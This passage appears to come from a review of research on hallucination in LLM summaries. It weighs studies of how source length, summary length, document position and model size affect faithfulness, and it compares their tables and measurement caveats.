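| ArXiv (papers) | 5,826 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 87,913 | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that models are less faithful when the important documents are in the middle, which was true for MultiXScience and MultiNews but not for the two collections of papers, where the middle was the best position. The effect was largest in SummHay, by far the longest dataset: moving the relevant documents from the beginning to the end raised the score by 22 points. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy against human labels was only about 63%, so differences of a point or two mean little.

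The same study separates source length from summary length. Its prompts fixed the number of sentences in each summary, for example six for an ArXiv paper, while the researchers added source documents one at a time. As the sources grew, faithfulness fell on MultiXScience, fell and then recovered on PubMed and ArXiv, and rose for most models on MultiNews. The researchers suggest that models start to concentrate on later documents once the source is long enough. The scoring may also contribute to the recovery, because an extra document can raise a sentence's highest score but never lower it.

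Merging separate summaries made GPT-4o less faithful in this study, although chunking had helped Llama 3.1 8B. The two results come from different output lengths as well as different models. Merging several summaries into six sentences forces a model to combine facts from different places, while an 800-word summary can leave most of those facts as they are.

### Summaries of several documents

*From Single to Multi* (Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on summarising 2 to 10 documents of about 750 words each. The documents were synthetic news articles and conversations written around known "insights", such as a particular company's figures. The models had to list the insights on a given subtopic as bullet points. A bullet counted as hallucinated if GPT-4o mini couldn't match it to any of the known insights.

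By this measure, hallucination rates averaged 20% to 45% for news and 52% to 75% for conversations. Going from 2 to 10 documents changed the rate by less than 5 percentage points for most models and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, models found a much smaller share of the insights when there were more documents.

These rates greatly overstate the share of unsupported details. The researchers read more than 700 bullets and found that most of the bullets counted as hallucinations were too general, repetitive or off the subtopic. Of GPT-4o's 55 errors on news, 22% misrepresented a detail and none were fabrications. Of the 60 errors by Qwen2 72B, the worst model in this respect, 36% misrepresented a detail and 3% were fabrications.

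The researchers also asked for summaries of subtopics that no document discussed, where the correct reply was "No insights found". GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway about 79% of the time and GPT-4o 44%. Models did this more often when given more documents. Longer sources therefore had little effect on the error rate when the documents covered the subtopic, but they increased fabrication when the documents did not, as they did for most models in RIKER.

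Later bullets were less accurate than earlier ones for all five models, whatever the number of documents. This was partly because GPT-4o and Gemini tended to finish with one or two general "takeaways". The first bullets were also often too broad to match an insight. Keeping only the first five bullets helped slightly, raising GPT-4o's F1 score by about 2.5 points.

Shorter summaries sometimes had higher hallucination rates. When Belém and colleagues asked only for insights that appeared in more than one document, the summaries got shorter, but the hallucination rate rose by 10 points for news and 4 for conversations. Most of the new errors were insights that appeared in only one document.

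### Why Vectara and FaithBench disagree about length

Vectara divided the articles in its relaunched leaderboard into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rose with length. In the 2024 version of FaithBench, Bao and colleagues found that some models did worse on short passages. In a sample of these errors, models had often added information from outside the passage.

Half of the FaithBench passages have fewer than 184 words, and few have more than 400, while Vectara's articles run up to 32,000 tokens, or about 25,000 words. The two findings could both be correct if models tend to pad summaries of very short passages and confuse details in very long ones.

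Summary length could explain much of Vectara's trend. The prompt's 20% cap allows 100 words for a 500-word article and 1,000 for a 5,000-word one. A longer summary is more likely to contain an error, even if each claim is just as reliable. Vectara's announcement doesn't give summary lengths for the ten groups, so readers can't correct for length using the published results.

Limiting length doesn't help every model. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a length limit lowered the rate of unfaithful summaries from 9.0% to 5.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama but raised it from 15.7% to 18.2% for Jais, a model of the same size. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that concise answers in question answering scored higher for faithfulness, but that the advantage disappeared after correcting for length.

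Another difference is that FaithBench relied on people to detect unsupported details, while Vectara used HHEM. If HHEM's error rates change with source length, as those of many detectors did in *LongNovel*, the change could create or hide a rise in the measured rate.

The FaithBench result is also fragile because the 2024 version has only 66 passages, so each model wrote about a dozen summaries for each fifth of the length range. Some passages are meant to cause errors. One is two sentences long and mentions the Disclosure song "Hourglass" and a James Taylor album of the same name, and GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album. If such passages are more common among the short ones, models would make more errors on short passages for a reason unrelated to length.

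Evidence from newer models tends to support Vectara's finding. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries of scientific papers with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a five-point scale for faithfulness, the human summaries scored 0.26 points higher than the models' for short papers and 0.57 points higher for long ones. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, so summary length probably explains less of this trend than of Vectara's.

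### Tests across model sizes

Yang and colleagues say they did not test models of different sizes. Wan and colleagues included Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and two sizes of Mixtral, but did not analyse the effect of size. The open models in Belém and colleagues' study have 70 and 72 billion parameters. Size also affects how well a model keeps to a length limit, as Zhang and colleagues found with Qwen2.5, so differences in summary length can easily confound a comparison of model sizes.

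*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) is the nearest test on long sources. It covers 100 American civil rights cases of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. A language model extracted details such as filing dates and settlements from each summary and compared them with those in an expert's summary. Precision is the share of the summary's details that match the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's details that the summary includes. The second model in each pair is larger, though only presumably for Claude and Gemini.

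| Models | Precision | Recall | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, 32B | 66.1%, 63.0% | 43.4%, 46.7% | 324, 371 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 27B | 65.9%, 64.7% | 38.0%, 37.8% | 264, 270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 | 63.6%, 62.4% | 53.5%, 52.6% | 695, 586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro | 57.4%, 66.6% | 59.3%, 55.3% | 559, 476 |

In three of the four pairs, the larger model was slightly less precise. This is weak evidence about unsupported details, because precision also falls when a model includes a correct detail that the expert left out. GPT-5 wrote the longest summaries of the 12 models tested, averaging 943 words, and had the lowest precision, at 54.7%.

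The effect of source length in this test is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Between the shortest and longest cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision rose from 63.4% to 68.1% and its recall fell from 63.6% to 47.9%. But the experts' summaries nearly tripled in length, from 470 to 1,339 words, while Gemini's grew only from 405 to 560. A longer expert summary tends to raise precision, because the model's details are more likely to match something in it, and to lower recall, because the model has more to cover.

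*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect of position across model sizes, but in long answers written from memory. The table shows the estimated share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer for one set of questions. The end rates are calculated from the relative increases the paper reports.

| Qwen3 model | Start | Relative increase | End | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
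| 0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 97% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

Bigger models' error rates grow by a larger proportion, partly because they start with so few errors. Measured in percentage points, the rise doesn't keep growing with model size above 4 billion parameters, and the largest model still made the fewest errors at the end. Chakrabarti nevertheless concludes from the proportional growth that bigger models are less reliable.

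Errors seemed to lead to more errors, especially in larger models. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. A summariser could repeat its mistakes in the same way if it relies more on its own earlier text as the summary grows, but it can still consult the source at every step, which might stop an early error from spreading. Nobody seems to have run the five-part test on several sizes of one model family, which would show whether larger models also lose more faithfulness towards the end of a summary.
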